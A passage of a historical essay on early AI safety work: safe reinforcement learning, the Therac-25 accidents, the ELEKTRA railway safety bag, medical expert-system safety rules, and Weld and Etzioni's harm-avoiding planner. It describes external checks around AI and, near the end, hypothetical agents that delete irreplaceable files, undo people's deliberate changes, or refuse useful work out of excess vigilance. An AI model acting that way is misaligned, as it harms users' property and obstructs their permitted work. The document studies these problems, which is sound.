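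They solved this with a Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control engineering that assigns a number to every state, somewhat like a measure of energy. In a simple version, every controller must reduce the number L by at least a fixed amount d at each step until the system reaches its goal:

L(next state) ≤ L(current state) − d

Since every controller reduces the same number, L, the learner can switch between them in any order and still make progress. If L starts at 100, falls by at least 2 at each step and reaches zero at the goal, the system gets there within 50 steps, however poor the learner's choices. Learning can improve speed or other measures of performance but cannot remove the guarantee. Perkins and Barto tested designs of this kind on four simulated control problems. The method depends on engineers who understand the system well enough to find a suitable function, and on a model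 that matches the real machine.

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel tried to protect a learner that knew less about its surroundings. Many exploration methods assume that a learner can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can try unfamiliar actions and recover from mistakes. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel observed that most physical systems would break before the learner had explored enough. They required the learner to keep a high enough probability, given its current beliefs about its surroundings, of being able to return to where it started.

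In one of their simulations, a robot explores a grid whose squares have heights from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can go down any drop but can climb only one level at a time. Of the 25 equally likely height combinations for two neighbouring squares, six would require a climb of two or more levels and are therefore impossible. Of the 19 possible moves, six, or about 32 per cent, are drops of two or more levels, which the robot cannot directly reverse. An ordinary explorer may go down such a drop to see something new and get stuck. The safe explorer goes down only if it estimates a high enough chance of finding another way back.

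Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding the best policy under this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm considers only some of the safe policies and may miss the best one. In their experiments, including simulated exploration of Martian terrain, the algorithm explored better than the standard methods because a robot that avoids getting stuck can keep going.

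The requirement gives limited protection. If a robot has a 99 per cent chance of being able to return from each of 100 independent trips, its chance of being able to return from all of them is about 37 per cent. The guarantee also covers only what the designer includes in the state. A rover could crush an instrument and drive home, and the program would count the trip as a successful return unless the state recorded the instrument's condition. Early planners had the same problem with effects missing from their operators.

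### Two kinds of restraint

The factory safeguards mostly protected people from a robot whose task was already fixed. The robot's path could still vary a little, and OSHA warns in its technical manual that these variations are difficult to predict. A fence beyond the robot's reach protects people despite the variations, and it would work equally well around a robot that was learning. But it would not protect the robot itself or anything else inside the fence, and it is no use when the robot has to work among people.

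The learning researchers had to restrict the choice of actions instead. They could not list the robot's movements beforehand, so they needed a property that would make a whole range of behaviour acceptable, such as a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, a quantity that always falls, or a way back to an earlier state. Each depends on a description of the world that the robot or its designers may get wrong. A fence requires much less knowledge, so it remains useful for machines that nobody fully understands. The NBS watchdog resembled both approaches, because it left the main controller alone but limited what the robot could do.

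By the late 1980s, people working on industrial robot safety had formed a community with several of the institutions of a discipline. NIOSH and the Japanese Ministry of Labour ran research programmes, and committees maintained standards. *A Safety Control System for a Robotic Workstation* (Kittiampon and Sneckenberger, 1985), from West Virginia University, developed another three-level scheme. Researchers also used results from other countries. For example, Helander and Karwan in New York and Zhang and colleagues in Lancaster both cited work by Noboru Sugimoto and K. Kawaguchi in Japan. But this community belonged more to occupational safety and engineering than to AI.

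Research on robot safety shows little sign of having exchanged ideas with research on safe learning. Zhang and colleagues cited ten works, on excavator control, robot hazards, safety standards and risk analysis. Heger's paper appeared a year later, so they could not have cited it, but they also cited no planning research, although the machine they studied made its own plans. Heger took his ideas about risk from decision theory, Perkins and Barto took theirs from control engineering, and Moldovan and Abbeel began with the theory of exploration. None of them presented their work as an extension of factory safety. This suggests that safe learning developed separately from factory safety, though it does not rule out a citation between them.

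The two groups had at least one connection in James Albus, first author on the NBS sensor report. In 1975 he had published CMAC, a method by which a robot arm could learn to control its movements. Reinforcement-learning researchers later used CMAC in many of their programs, but they do not seem to have taken up the bureau's work on safety.

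## 1986 to 2001: Making expert systems safe in hospitals, railways and industry

A fence can protect workers from a badly programmed robot, but it can't protect a patient whose doctor follows a computer's bad advice. By the late 1980s, hospitals, railways and chemical plants were using programs in places where a wrong output could kill someone. Some of these programs were expert systems, and researchers in Britain, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands studied how to make them safe. These researchers came closer to forming a community than anyone else who worked on the dangers of AI before AI safety had a name.

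### When a correct program is unsafe

In 1986, Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, published the survey *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, which distinguished safety from reliability. A reliable program does what its specification requires, but the specification may be dangerous.

One of her examples, from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, was a real accident, unlike Wiener's examples of literal obedience. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into a reactor. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave its controls as they were. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at the low rate. The reactor overheated and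 discharged its contents into the air.

Testing a program against its specification will not reveal a mistake of this kind. Leveson recommended hazard analysis, which begins with the harm and works backwards. In a common version, the fault tree, an engineer writes the hazard at the top, such as "the reactor overheats", and asks what could directly cause it. Each cause then gets the same treatment. If any one of several causes is enough, an OR gate joins them. If all of them have to happen together, an AND gate joins them, and their probabilities multiply when they are independent:

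P(accident) = P(program gives a dangerous command) × P(separate safeguard fails)

If each of these happens once in a thousand operations, the accident happens once in a million, compared with once in a thousand without the safeguard.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that contained no AI, showed what could happen when a manufacturer removed the safeguard. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

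The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target in front of the patient. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The company decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years.

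In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to electrons. The software had already begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register any correction made during that time. It moved the target out of the way, as electron treatment required, but kept the beam at X-ray strength. The patient should have received 180 rads but probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. Another patient at the same hospital received an overdose three weeks later.

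A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The software added one to a variable each time it ran a set-up routine, and it checked the position of the equipment only if the variable was not zero. The variable could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If an operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the treatment started without the check.

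The company had used a fault tree for a safety analysis in 1983. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis apparently left out the software, on the grounds that testing had reduced programming errors and that programs do not wear out. In one box of the tree, the company gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. When a patient in Georgia told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that it was impossible. The company gave hospitals similar assurances after later accidents.

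Unlike the chemical plant's computer, the Therac-25 had programming errors. Investigators found related errors in the Therac-20, where they had injured nobody because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. Nobody could have judged from the program alone that a mistake harmless in the Therac-20 would be fatal in the Therac-25.

### The railway safety bag

Austrian engineers kept an independent safeguard and used AI to build it. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specified a safety module for ELEKTRA, an electronic railway interlocking that ITT-Austria was developing. An interlocking prevents signals and points from being set in combinations that would let trains collide or derail. The module was a production system, a program that compares if-then rules with a store of current facts. The prototype was to have between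 100 and 200 "safety assertions" written as such rules.

The arrangement became known as a safety bag. A logic channel decides what the railway equipment should do, and a safety channel checks each command before the equipment obeys it. Suppose a signaller asks for a route from signal S1, over points P7, to platform 2:

1. The logic channel works out that P7 must be set towards the platform and locked, and that S1 can then turn green.
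2. It moves and locks P7. A programming error has made it lose track of a wagon standing at platform 2, so it issues the command to turn S1 green.
3. The safety channel looks up its own record of the track and finds that the platform is occupied.
4. One of its rules applies: if a command would clear a signal, and any section of the route ahead is occupied, reject the command.
5. The equipment needs both channels to agree, so S1 stays red and the train waits.

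The safety channel, like the watchdog computer that guarded a robot at the US National Bureau of Standards, is separate from the program it checks and simpler, because it never has to find a good route. Different people can also write its rules, which makes it less likely to repeat the logic channel's mistakes. Kantz and Koza explain in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (1995) that ELEKTRA also ran three copies of its computers at once. The copies protected against hardware failures, and the two different channels protected against design errors.

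The idea of checking a railway command twice predates the rule-based version. *Sequential checking of railway control signals* (Norton, 1979), a patent application for the Westinghouse Brake and Signal Company, described a computer-based control system with further safety checks on top of the normal interlocking. AI gave the Austrian engineers a convenient way to write the checks as separate rules that an expert could read.

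This technique has perhaps the best record of use of all the early ones. The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. In 2002 the company, by then part of Alcatel, delivered one with 188 sets of points to a marshalling yard at Wels, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002). ELEKTRA used AI to prevent harm from an ordinary program, but the method would work equally well the other way round, with simple rules checking a complicated AI system.

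This approach also depends on a red signal being nearly always safe, which lets the safety channel reject any doubtful command. The same policy would be unsafe in medicine, because some patients would die if doctors refused every doubtful treatment.

### The Boden report

In Britain, the Council for Science and Society, a charity that studied the social effects of technology, set up a working party on expert systems under the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues (1989) published its report as *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge Based Systems*. The working party's members included Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, and people from outside computing, a group almost entirely missing from Michie's meeting at Serbelloni.

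The report treated a system that acts without a person in between as the most dangerous kind. Its examples, as Tebbutt (1989) relayed them in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, a column for computer dealers, included missiles, power stations, unmanned battlefield vehicles and programs that trade shares with one another. If all the trading programs decided to sell at once, the market would "sink like a rock". The working party also listed ways in which a system could fail:

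- The information in it is wrong.
- The rules that process the information are unreliable.
- The system and its user understand a term differently.
- The program receives an input that nobody expected.
- The people affected by its conclusions do not share the values built into it.

Engineers could look for the first four by testing the system or talking to its users. The last can remain after everything else is right. It is close to what later researchers meant by alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what people intend.

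Accounts differ on how far the working party wanted to restrict such systems. In 1990 the cognitive scientist John Fox cited it as calling for restrictions on unsupervised or autonomous systems where safety was at stake. Reviewers in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* gave a milder impression (*Book reviews*, Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990). Richard Thomas of Leeds University quoted the working party as "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous applications, and regretted that it had not been possible to rule out safety-critical uses altogether. J. A. G. Hawkins, who worked in industry, counted thirteen recommendations, including industry standards and codes of practice. Nicholls, of Oxford's Programming Research Group, found some of them too vague to adopt and feared that AI developers would ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems.

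Nicholls also explained why a faulty expert system might be worse than other faulty software. Its designers made it seem natural and human, so people were more likely to believe its mistakes. Some systems displayed the reasoning behind their advice, but few users could evaluate it, and seeing it might only make them more confident. Explanation alone therefore might not keep people in control.

### Sound advice can still be unsafe

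Fox worked on medical expert systems at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in the same issue as the reviews, Fox (1990) argued that AI researchers had concentrated on how programs draw conclusions and neglected how they should decide what to do. A program that correctly infers that a patient probably has an infection still needs a way to weigh the dangers of each treatment and of waiting for another test.

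Statistical decision theory offers a method, which is to choose the action with the best expected result given the probabilities and the costs. Fox agreed that AI researchers should learn it, but thought it too rigid. It assumes that somebody has already settled which decision to make and what the options are. Good human experts notice that a decision is needed, revise the options when new information arrives, and know which decisions to leave to others. Fox wanted programs to do this too, and to be able to examine:

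- the options, the data and the assumptions behind a decision
- its goals, meaning what the decision is supposed to achieve
- the methods in use, and the conditions under which those methods are reliable

People supervising the program had to be able to examine the same things. It had to be possible to find out why an error had occurred, and a skilled supervisor should be able to take control "where it is practical and appropriate". In 1972, Michie's group had hoped for separate programs that would understand other programs. Fox asked for the decision-making program itself to keep its reasons in a form people could inspect, which was much more manageable for a program made of rules.

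In the editorial, Fox wanted programs to be able to revise their own goals as circumstances changed, partly so that they could cope without constant supervision. But this ability also makes a program harder to predict. He did say that combining logic with probability was not an adequate basis for fully autonomous decisions.

Fox developed the argument in a 1993 article, *On the Soundness and Safety of Expert Systems*. The following year, he and his colleagues took it to an Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE) meeting in London on knowledge-based systems for safety-critical applications. In *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994) distinguished intrinsic safety, which concerns whether a system's knowledge is consistent and its programs work, from consequential safety, which concerns what happens when someone acts on its advice. The advice could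 be unsafe even if the knowledge base contained no demonstrable errors and the programs ran as intended, because medical knowledge is always incomplete and people may not understand where it stops applying.

This is Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety, applied to knowledge. The problem is harder to deal with here because nobody can write down medical knowledge that doctors do not have, whereas the engineers at the chemical plant could have corrected their specification by thinking about it for longer.

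### General safety rules for medicine

The paper came from a project called RED, whose members included computer scientists and the legal scholars Richard Susskind and Colin Tapper. Its members looked for safety rules general enough to apply to many diseases. Peter Hammond and colleagues found such rules by studying the written protocols doctors followed when treating cancer. For example, a doctor should anticipate foreseeable hazards and take preventive action, avoid adding to an existing hazard, and monitor the patient for signs of harm.

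Fox and Subrata Das brought the work together in *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, a notice to other AI researchers, Fox (2001) described the book as combining logic programming and AI planning with methods from software engineering. The book centred on PROforma, a language for describing medical decisions and plans. A PROforma program derives a goal from data, lists options that might achieve it, collects arguments for and against each, recommends one, and then carries out a plan whose results become new data.

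A simplified example shows where safety comes in. A patient is receiving cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys.

1. **Data.** The patient has a fever and very few white blood cells, so an infection is likely.
2. **Goal.** Treat the infection quickly, because it could be fatal within hours.
3. **Options.** The program finds two antibiotics, gentamicin and ceftazidime.
4. **Arguments.** Both drugs act against the likely bacteria, which gives each one point. The hospital's laboratory results favour gentamicin, which gives it another.

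On these arguments, gentamicin scores two points to one. But gentamicin can also damage the kidneys. The program may contain both this fact and the one about cisplatin and still recommend gentamicin, because nothing connects them. The advice is then dangerous even though every statement in the knowledge base is true.

The program applies the general rule about not adding to an existing hazard. Since the current treatment can damage the kidneys, gentamicin can damage them too, and another option is available, the program produces an argument against gentamicin. PROforma allowed an argument either to count against an option or to exclude it completely. If this argument excludes gentamicin, the program recommends ceftazidime and gives the reason, and the doctor can accept or overrule the recommendation. The rule about monitoring then adds regular kidney tests to the plan, and a bad result starts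 a new decision.

Protecting the kidneys is not part of the goal in this example, so a classical planner would have ignored the damage. Hammond's rules supplied a list of things to protect beyond the immediate goal. Because the rules referred to hazards in general, nobody had to write a separate one for every pair of drugs. The same rule would warn against combining two drugs that harmed hearing.

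As in planning, an unrecorded effect produces no warning. The rules can also conflict. If gentamicin were the only antibiotic likely to work, a rule that always excluded it could kill the patient, so the program would have to weigh the hazard against the benefit. A railway safety channel can avoid this trade-off by stopping the train. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson later treated managing hazards while a system is running as one of four approaches to safety, along with careful software engineering, control over the quality of the medical content, and documentation good enough for users to review.

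### Neural networks and systems that keep learning

Doctors and engineers can read an expert system's rules and object to them, but they learn very little from reading the large set of numbers that stores what a neural network has learned. By the mid-1990s, engineers were using neural networks as well as rules, and it was less clear how to argue that the networks were safe. The control engineer Michael Rodd raised this doubt in the title of a 1995 article, *Safe AI—Is This Possible?* A 2022 report on self-driving vehicles and surgical robots has almost the same title, *Safe AI – How is this Possible?*, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

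*The Knowledge Engineering Review* devoted an issue to safety in 1997. Robertson (1997) introduced its four papers in a *Guest Editorial*. Gurr studied how to present a safety argument so that people from different engineering backgrounds could follow it. Price and colleagues used AI models to help with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each component might fail and what would follow. Krause and colleagues surveyed programs that could help people construct safety arguments.

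The fourth paper, by Sharkey and Sharkey, was about neural networks. Since nobody could prove in advance how a trained network would behave, they considered statistical arguments, in particular estimates of how well a network would handle inputs it had not been trained on. Robertson thought this approach might suit hazardous situations that were too unpredictable for precise analysis.

Statistical arguments work well for modest claims and very badly for extreme ones. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour of operation. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, which gives roughly:

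n ≈ 3 ÷ p

It takes about 3,000 hours of testing to support a claim of one failure in a thousand hours. For the most serious failures in large aircraft, the accepted limit was one in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years to support by testing alone. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had published this kind of argument about software in general in 1993. The test conditions must also resemble real use, and the system must not change during or after the test.

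Ken Frith, a safety consultant, raised the last condition in 2000 on a University of York mailing list about safety-critical systems. Some of his firm's clients wanted to use expert systems or neural networks in safety-related equipment. The firm usually advised against using them for safety-critical functions, but customers were increasingly unwilling to accept this. He asked how anyone could give assurance for "something that has the ability to change itself" as it learned. A test would apply only to the version tested. He feared that if safety engineers ignored the problem, users would go ahead without them.

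Leveson, Littlewood and at least six others took part in the discussion, which lasted about four days. Chris Harper, a doctoral student at the University of the West of England, wrote a 25-page reply. As Harper relates in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, several members had between them arrived at advice for an engineer who faced the problem immediately:

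1. Redesign the system to do without AI.
2. If the customer refuses, isolate the AI or put an interlock of non-AI components around it, based on an analysis of the hazards.
3. If that is impossible, withdraw from the project.

Peter Ladkin added that an engineer who withdrew could cite professional codes of practice, which required members to tell a customer when something could not be done. The second option is in effect a safety bag around an AI system. None of the three options makes the AI itself safer, and the advice was useful because engineers could follow it without knowing how to do that.

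Harper asked why the existing methods failed. Formal methods can prove that a program matches its specification, but the proof assumes that the specification describes the right behaviour. With an intelligent system, the behaviour is the uncertain part. Harper thought engineers had focused on building systems without errors and had done too little to develop theories that predict what an intelligent system will do in its surroundings. He accepted that such theories would rest on observation and could never be conclusively proved, but the same was true of Newton's laws, which engineers already relied on in flight control.

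He also examined where the aircraft limit of one in a billion came from. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident in a million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Assuming a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each could have a share of:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The other nine tenths of the accidents came from human error, bad weather and similar causes. The calculation therefore assumed that a pilot dealt with the outside world and that the machinery only passed on the pilot's commands. Once a system decides how to respond to the weather, some of those accidents count as system failures too, and the calculation no longer supports the figure.

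Harper illustrated this with the Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft landed too fast, after air traffic controllers had given the pilots wrong information about the wind, and its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels. The braking system was designed not to engage until the weight was even, since uneven braking can send an aircraft off the side of the runway, and it engaged too late. Harper concluded that the design had no flaw and that some danger always comes from the surroundings. That conclusion is debatable, because the system did what its specification required in a situation where doing so gave a bad result, which is how Leveson had described the chemical reactor.

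### A small community

Fox, Frith and the members of Boden's working party all identified specific ways AI systems could injure people. The techniques also pass the test, because another engineer could build a safety bag, and another programmer could write a medical plan in PROforma and add Hammond's rules.

There is better evidence of a community here than in any of the earlier strands, because its members dealt directly with the safety of AI and kept coming across one another's work. Erik Hollnagel edited a book from a 1988 seminar in Copenhagen on safety and risks in expert systems. Nicholls's fellow reviewer Jerome Ravetz quoted one contributor's summary of the problem with expert systems, that "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand". Ravetz belonged to the council that had sponsored the Boden report, and his review appeared in the issue that opened with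 Fox's editorial. The IEE meeting, the 1997 issue and the York discussion followed. In Utrecht, Lucas also argued in *Logic engineering in medicine* (1995) that the dangers of medicine created a need for systems built on logic.

These researchers also had contact with the system safety tradition, which the people who studied safe learning apparently lacked. Leveson joined the York discussion. J. Robert Taylor, who wrote about the limits of expert systems in Hollnagel's book, had published on software fault trees at a Danish laboratory, and Leveson had cited that work in 1986. Robertson identified the common theme of the 1997 papers as the need to fit AI methods into acceptable safety engineering cultures.

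But the community was very small. The 1994 paper has thirteen authors, the 1997 issue had four papers, and Harper names eight people in the York discussion. Much of the activity also went through Fox, whose colleagues included Das, Hammond and Krause. The meetings were mostly single events. A larger group worked on the verification and validation of expert systems, which O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) surveyed in *Expert system verification and validation*, but its members were concerned with quality in general, and with financial loss as much as injury.

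Software safety had begun to acquire the institutions of a discipline, including a teaching module, *Software Safety*, that Leveson (1987) wrote for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The safety of AI in particular was not a discipline, and nobody seems to have set up a regular conference, journal or course for it. A student who wanted to work on it had to join a group in medical computing or safety engineering.

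The community also depended heavily on knowledge being written in symbols that people could read. This allowed its members to look for contradictions in a knowledge base, trace a recommendation to its reasons and add a safety rule. As AI research moved towards systems that learned from data, most of these methods no longer applied. The Sharkeys' statistical arguments and the safety bag were exceptions, since neither requires anyone to understand how the system reaches its decisions.

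Parts of the work survived separately. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems published between 1998 and 2000, describes the safety bag as a technique for protecting against software errors. It also advises against using AI to correct faults except where the safety requirements are lowest. Fox went on developing medical systems and reviewed the results in *The CREDO stack*. In 2014, fourteen years after the book came out, Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed him. *John Fox on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2014) introduces Fox as someone who had spent many years studying AI safety.

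Safety engineers went on discussing AI on their own mailing lists. In 2018 Rob Alexander told one list that researchers at the AI company DeepMind had begun to distinguish a system's "ideal" specification (what its designers want) from its "revealed" specification (what it does). He added that the problem was not restricted to machine learning. In *AI and safety*, another member, Olwen, suggested that aircraft makers would gain more from simple rule-based checks than from AI whose safety was hard to analyse.

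## 1994 to 2001: A planner that obeys a version of Asimov's First Law

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni at the University of Washington published a method for building a limited version of Asimov's First Law into the planner that chose an agent's actions. They were working on softbots, a 1990s word for software agents that act through computer commands instead of a robot body. Fox and his colleagues wrote safety rules for programs that advised doctors, who could still reject the advice. A softbot acted on its own, and once it had run a command to delete a file, an objection came too late to prevent the deletion.

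### Two kinds of damage

Weld and Etzioni began with two machines that did what they were told. The softbot freed disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, and a construction robot filled a pothole but left a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The robot could have cleaned up before it left, but the softbot could not bring the files back, so their method has one kind of rule for damage that an agent must never cause and another for messes it must clean up.

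They asked four questions and gave definite answers to three of them:

- How should a designer define harm? They proposed two kinds of constraint, called dont-disturb and restore.
- How can an agent avoid harm without an unmanageable amount of computation? They extended the method that planners already used to detect threats to a plan.
- What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? They ranked dont-disturb constraints above the user's goal, and the goal above restore constraints.
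- When should an agent prevent a person from harming herself? They only sketched an answer and listed its problems.

### Why they did not use utility functions

One way to represent harm is with a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world from better to worse. The agent then looks for the plan with the best result. A utility function can express fine distinctions, such as how much inconvenience is worth accepting to save a file. But finding the best plan may require examining every possible plan, whereas an ordinary planner can stop at the first one that reaches its goal. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Several research groups were trying to make such searches practical, but Weld and Etzioni thought many problems remained.

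Weld and Etzioni also considered a general temporal logic, which can state what must hold at different times. An agent could use it to prove that each action was harmless before carrying it out, but the proofs would take too much computation. Planners that accepted goals about periods of time already existed, including one that Weld had helped to write, but they were too slow.

A designer could instead build an agent that reacts to its surroundings without planning, and make each reaction safe by hand. The designer would then have to repeat the work for every goal the agent might receive and for every user with a different idea of harm.

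Weld and Etzioni chose a less expressive language that was easier to add to a standard planner. Their constraints can forbid results but can't rank one forbidden result as worse than another. The agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. They kept the usual assumptions of classical planning and required each action's description to list everything the action changes.

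### Protecting what is already true

The stronger constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence that may contain variables. Putting particular objects in place of the variables gives an instance of C. If W₀ is the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and W₁ to Wₙ are the states after each action, a plan satisfies the constraint when this holds for every instance:

if the instance is true in W₀, it is true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ

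The rule for protecting files was:

dont-disturb(f is on tape OR f is a file)

If a file called paper.tex exists at the start, the instance for paper.tex is true, and the agent must keep it true. The agent may delete the file only if a copy exists on tape.

The starting state is the reference point because the agent should be responsible only for violations it creates. For example, if the constraint protects the privacy of a user's files but other people can already read one of them, the agent must not expose any more files, but it does not have to fix that one. The definition also lets an agent delete its own temporary files. Because those files did not exist at the start, their instances of the rule are false in W₀, so the constraint does not protect them.

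This choice also prevents the constraints from contradicting one another. No agent can obey two rules that require a door to be both open and shut, but dont-disturb(the door is open) and dont-disturb(the door is shut) are compatible, because only one of them describes the door at the start. An agent that did nothing would satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints, so a user can add new ones without checking them against the old ones. Enough of them, though, might leave the agent with no permissible way to do its job.

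As a deliberately odd example, Weld and Etzioni wrote that dont-disturb(P(x) AND NOT P(x)) was legal and would stop the agent from changing whether P was true of anything. Read literally, their definition does not support this, because a contradiction is never true in the starting state and so the constraint protects nothing. Two separate constraints, one for P(x) and one for NOT P(x), would have the effect they wanted.

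### How the planner saves paper.tex

Before adding any action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint to determine whether the effect would violate the constraint always, never or only under some condition. For example, if the constraint is "P or Q" and an action makes P false, the action violates the constraint only if Q is also false.

Suppose a user orders a softbot to reduce disk use, and the planner considers the Unix command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file. After the command, paper.tex is no longer a file. The constraint requires it to be a file or to be on tape, so the test returns the condition "paper.tex is not on tape". Whenever the test finds a possible violation, the planner has to use one of four repairs:

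1. *Disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start. Since paper.tex existed at the start, this does not apply. It would apply to a temporary file that the agent had created.
2. *Confront* the threat if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by making sure that they do not arise. Earlier planners did this when they took the pay cheque out of the briefcase before moving it. The command deletes the file in all circumstances, so there is nothing to confront.
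3. *Evade* the threat by making the condition for a violation false. The planner works backwards through the action to find what must be true before it. Here, paper.tex must be on tape, so the planner adds a step that copies it there.
4. *Refuse* to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

The softbot must therefore either archive the file before deleting it or leave it alone. If it had no tape and could not free enough space any other way, it would disobey the order.

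This solves the problem in the example, but the planner protects what the user cares about only where the rule describes it. If the agent could also empty a file without removing it, it could free space by erasing the contents of paper.tex. The planner would find no violation because the file would still exist. Wiener had warned that a machine might carry out a badly chosen goal literally, and a planner can follow a badly chosen prohibition just as literally.

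### The cost of checking

Checking an action against a constraint takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects in the action and c is the number of basic statements in the constraint. If the action has three effects and the constraint has two statements, the check takes about six comparisons. With 50 constraints of that size, the planner makes about 300 comparisons for each such action it adds, or about 6,000 for 20 actions.

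The repairs also take time. Refusing an action takes a fixed amount of time, while disavowing a threat may require a search through the description of the starting state. Evading or confronting a threat creates new subgoals for the planner to achieve.

The number of plans the planner will have to consider is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer possibilities, which can make planning faster. But the remaining safe plan may be much longer, and if there isn't one, the planner may never stop searching. The test can also be too strict when the planner has not yet decided which object an action will affect. The planner may then miss a safe plan, but it will not accept an unsafe one. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

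The claim that the method was tractable therefore applied only to the test for harm. Planning could still take a very long time, with or without the constraints.

### Cleaning up afterwards

A dont-disturb constraint is too strict for many ordinary tasks. To search an old mail file, a softbot may have to uncompress it, and there is no harm in that if it compresses the file again. The weaker constraint restore(C) therefore applies only when the plan has finished:

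if an instance is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false

Someone who writes restore(f is compressed) wants the agent to recompress any file it has uncompressed. If the user orders the agent to leave a particular file uncompressed, the order takes priority. Weld and Etzioni also wanted an order to take priority when the agent could not carry it out without leaving something unrestored. Their formal definition is stricter, because it makes an exception only if the goal itself contradicts the constraint, but their algorithm follows the looser rule.

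The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the planner finds a safe plan for the user's goal and ignores tidiness. In the second, it tests each of the plan's effects against the restore constraints. If an action has undone something that was true at the start, the planner adds a goal to restore it. If every way of reaching a clean-up goal fails, the planner drops that goal and moves to the next.

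Cleaning up can make another mess, so the planner has to test the clean-up actions too. For example, a robot that wipes a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can then add a step to sweep the floor afterwards or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

The separation between the phases can also cause failure. Suppose a robot has to fetch a document from a locked drawer and can either break the lock or find the key. Nothing in the first phase favours the key. If the planner chooses to break the lock, it may be unable to repair the lock in the second phase, even though a tidy plan was available. The planner could go back and change its choice, but it might then have to search through every way of reaching the goal.

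Weld and Etzioni wrote that this had not happened in the cases they had studied. Most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and they conjectured that an agent can usually clean up several messes in any order without undoing its earlier work. If so, the extra effort grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. They gave examples and analyzed the algorithm but reported no experiments, so it remained unclear how often real tasks would fit the conjecture.

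### What they left unsolved

The constraints worked only for an agent that knew everything relevant about the starting state, could predict the exact result of each action and was the only cause of change. But a real computer has other users, and if one of them created a file after the softbot started, the rule would not protect it, because the softbot's model of W₀ would not include the file. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

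Someone also had to write the list of harms. Weld and Etzioni did not claim that their constraints were the right way to represent harm, and they gave no method for deciding which constraints an agent needed. Later researchers looked for ways to reduce this work. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent ask the user which side effects are safe, using as few questions as possible.

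Neither kind of constraint handles resources well. An agent can't restore eggs after making an omelette, and a rule against breaking any eggs would make omelettes impossible. Weld and Etzioni suggested another constraint, min-consume, that would make the agent use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least might require examining every plan, which is why they had avoided utility functions.

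They had even more trouble with the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by failing to act. They called an agent "vigilant" if it prevented people from harming themselves, and considered programs that ask for confirmation before deleting files a primitive example. They considered adding a name to each constraint to specify whose actions it covered. With "self", the agent would control only its own behaviour. With "Sam", it would also clean up after Sam and try to stop Sam from breaking the rule. With "everyone", it would do this for all other agents.

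A vigilant agent would go wrong quickly because it does not know what other people are trying to do. It might put away tools that someone was still using, or undo a change that someone had made on purpose. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Asimov had drawn plots from similar difficulties, but these arose from trying to write the law for an actual planner.

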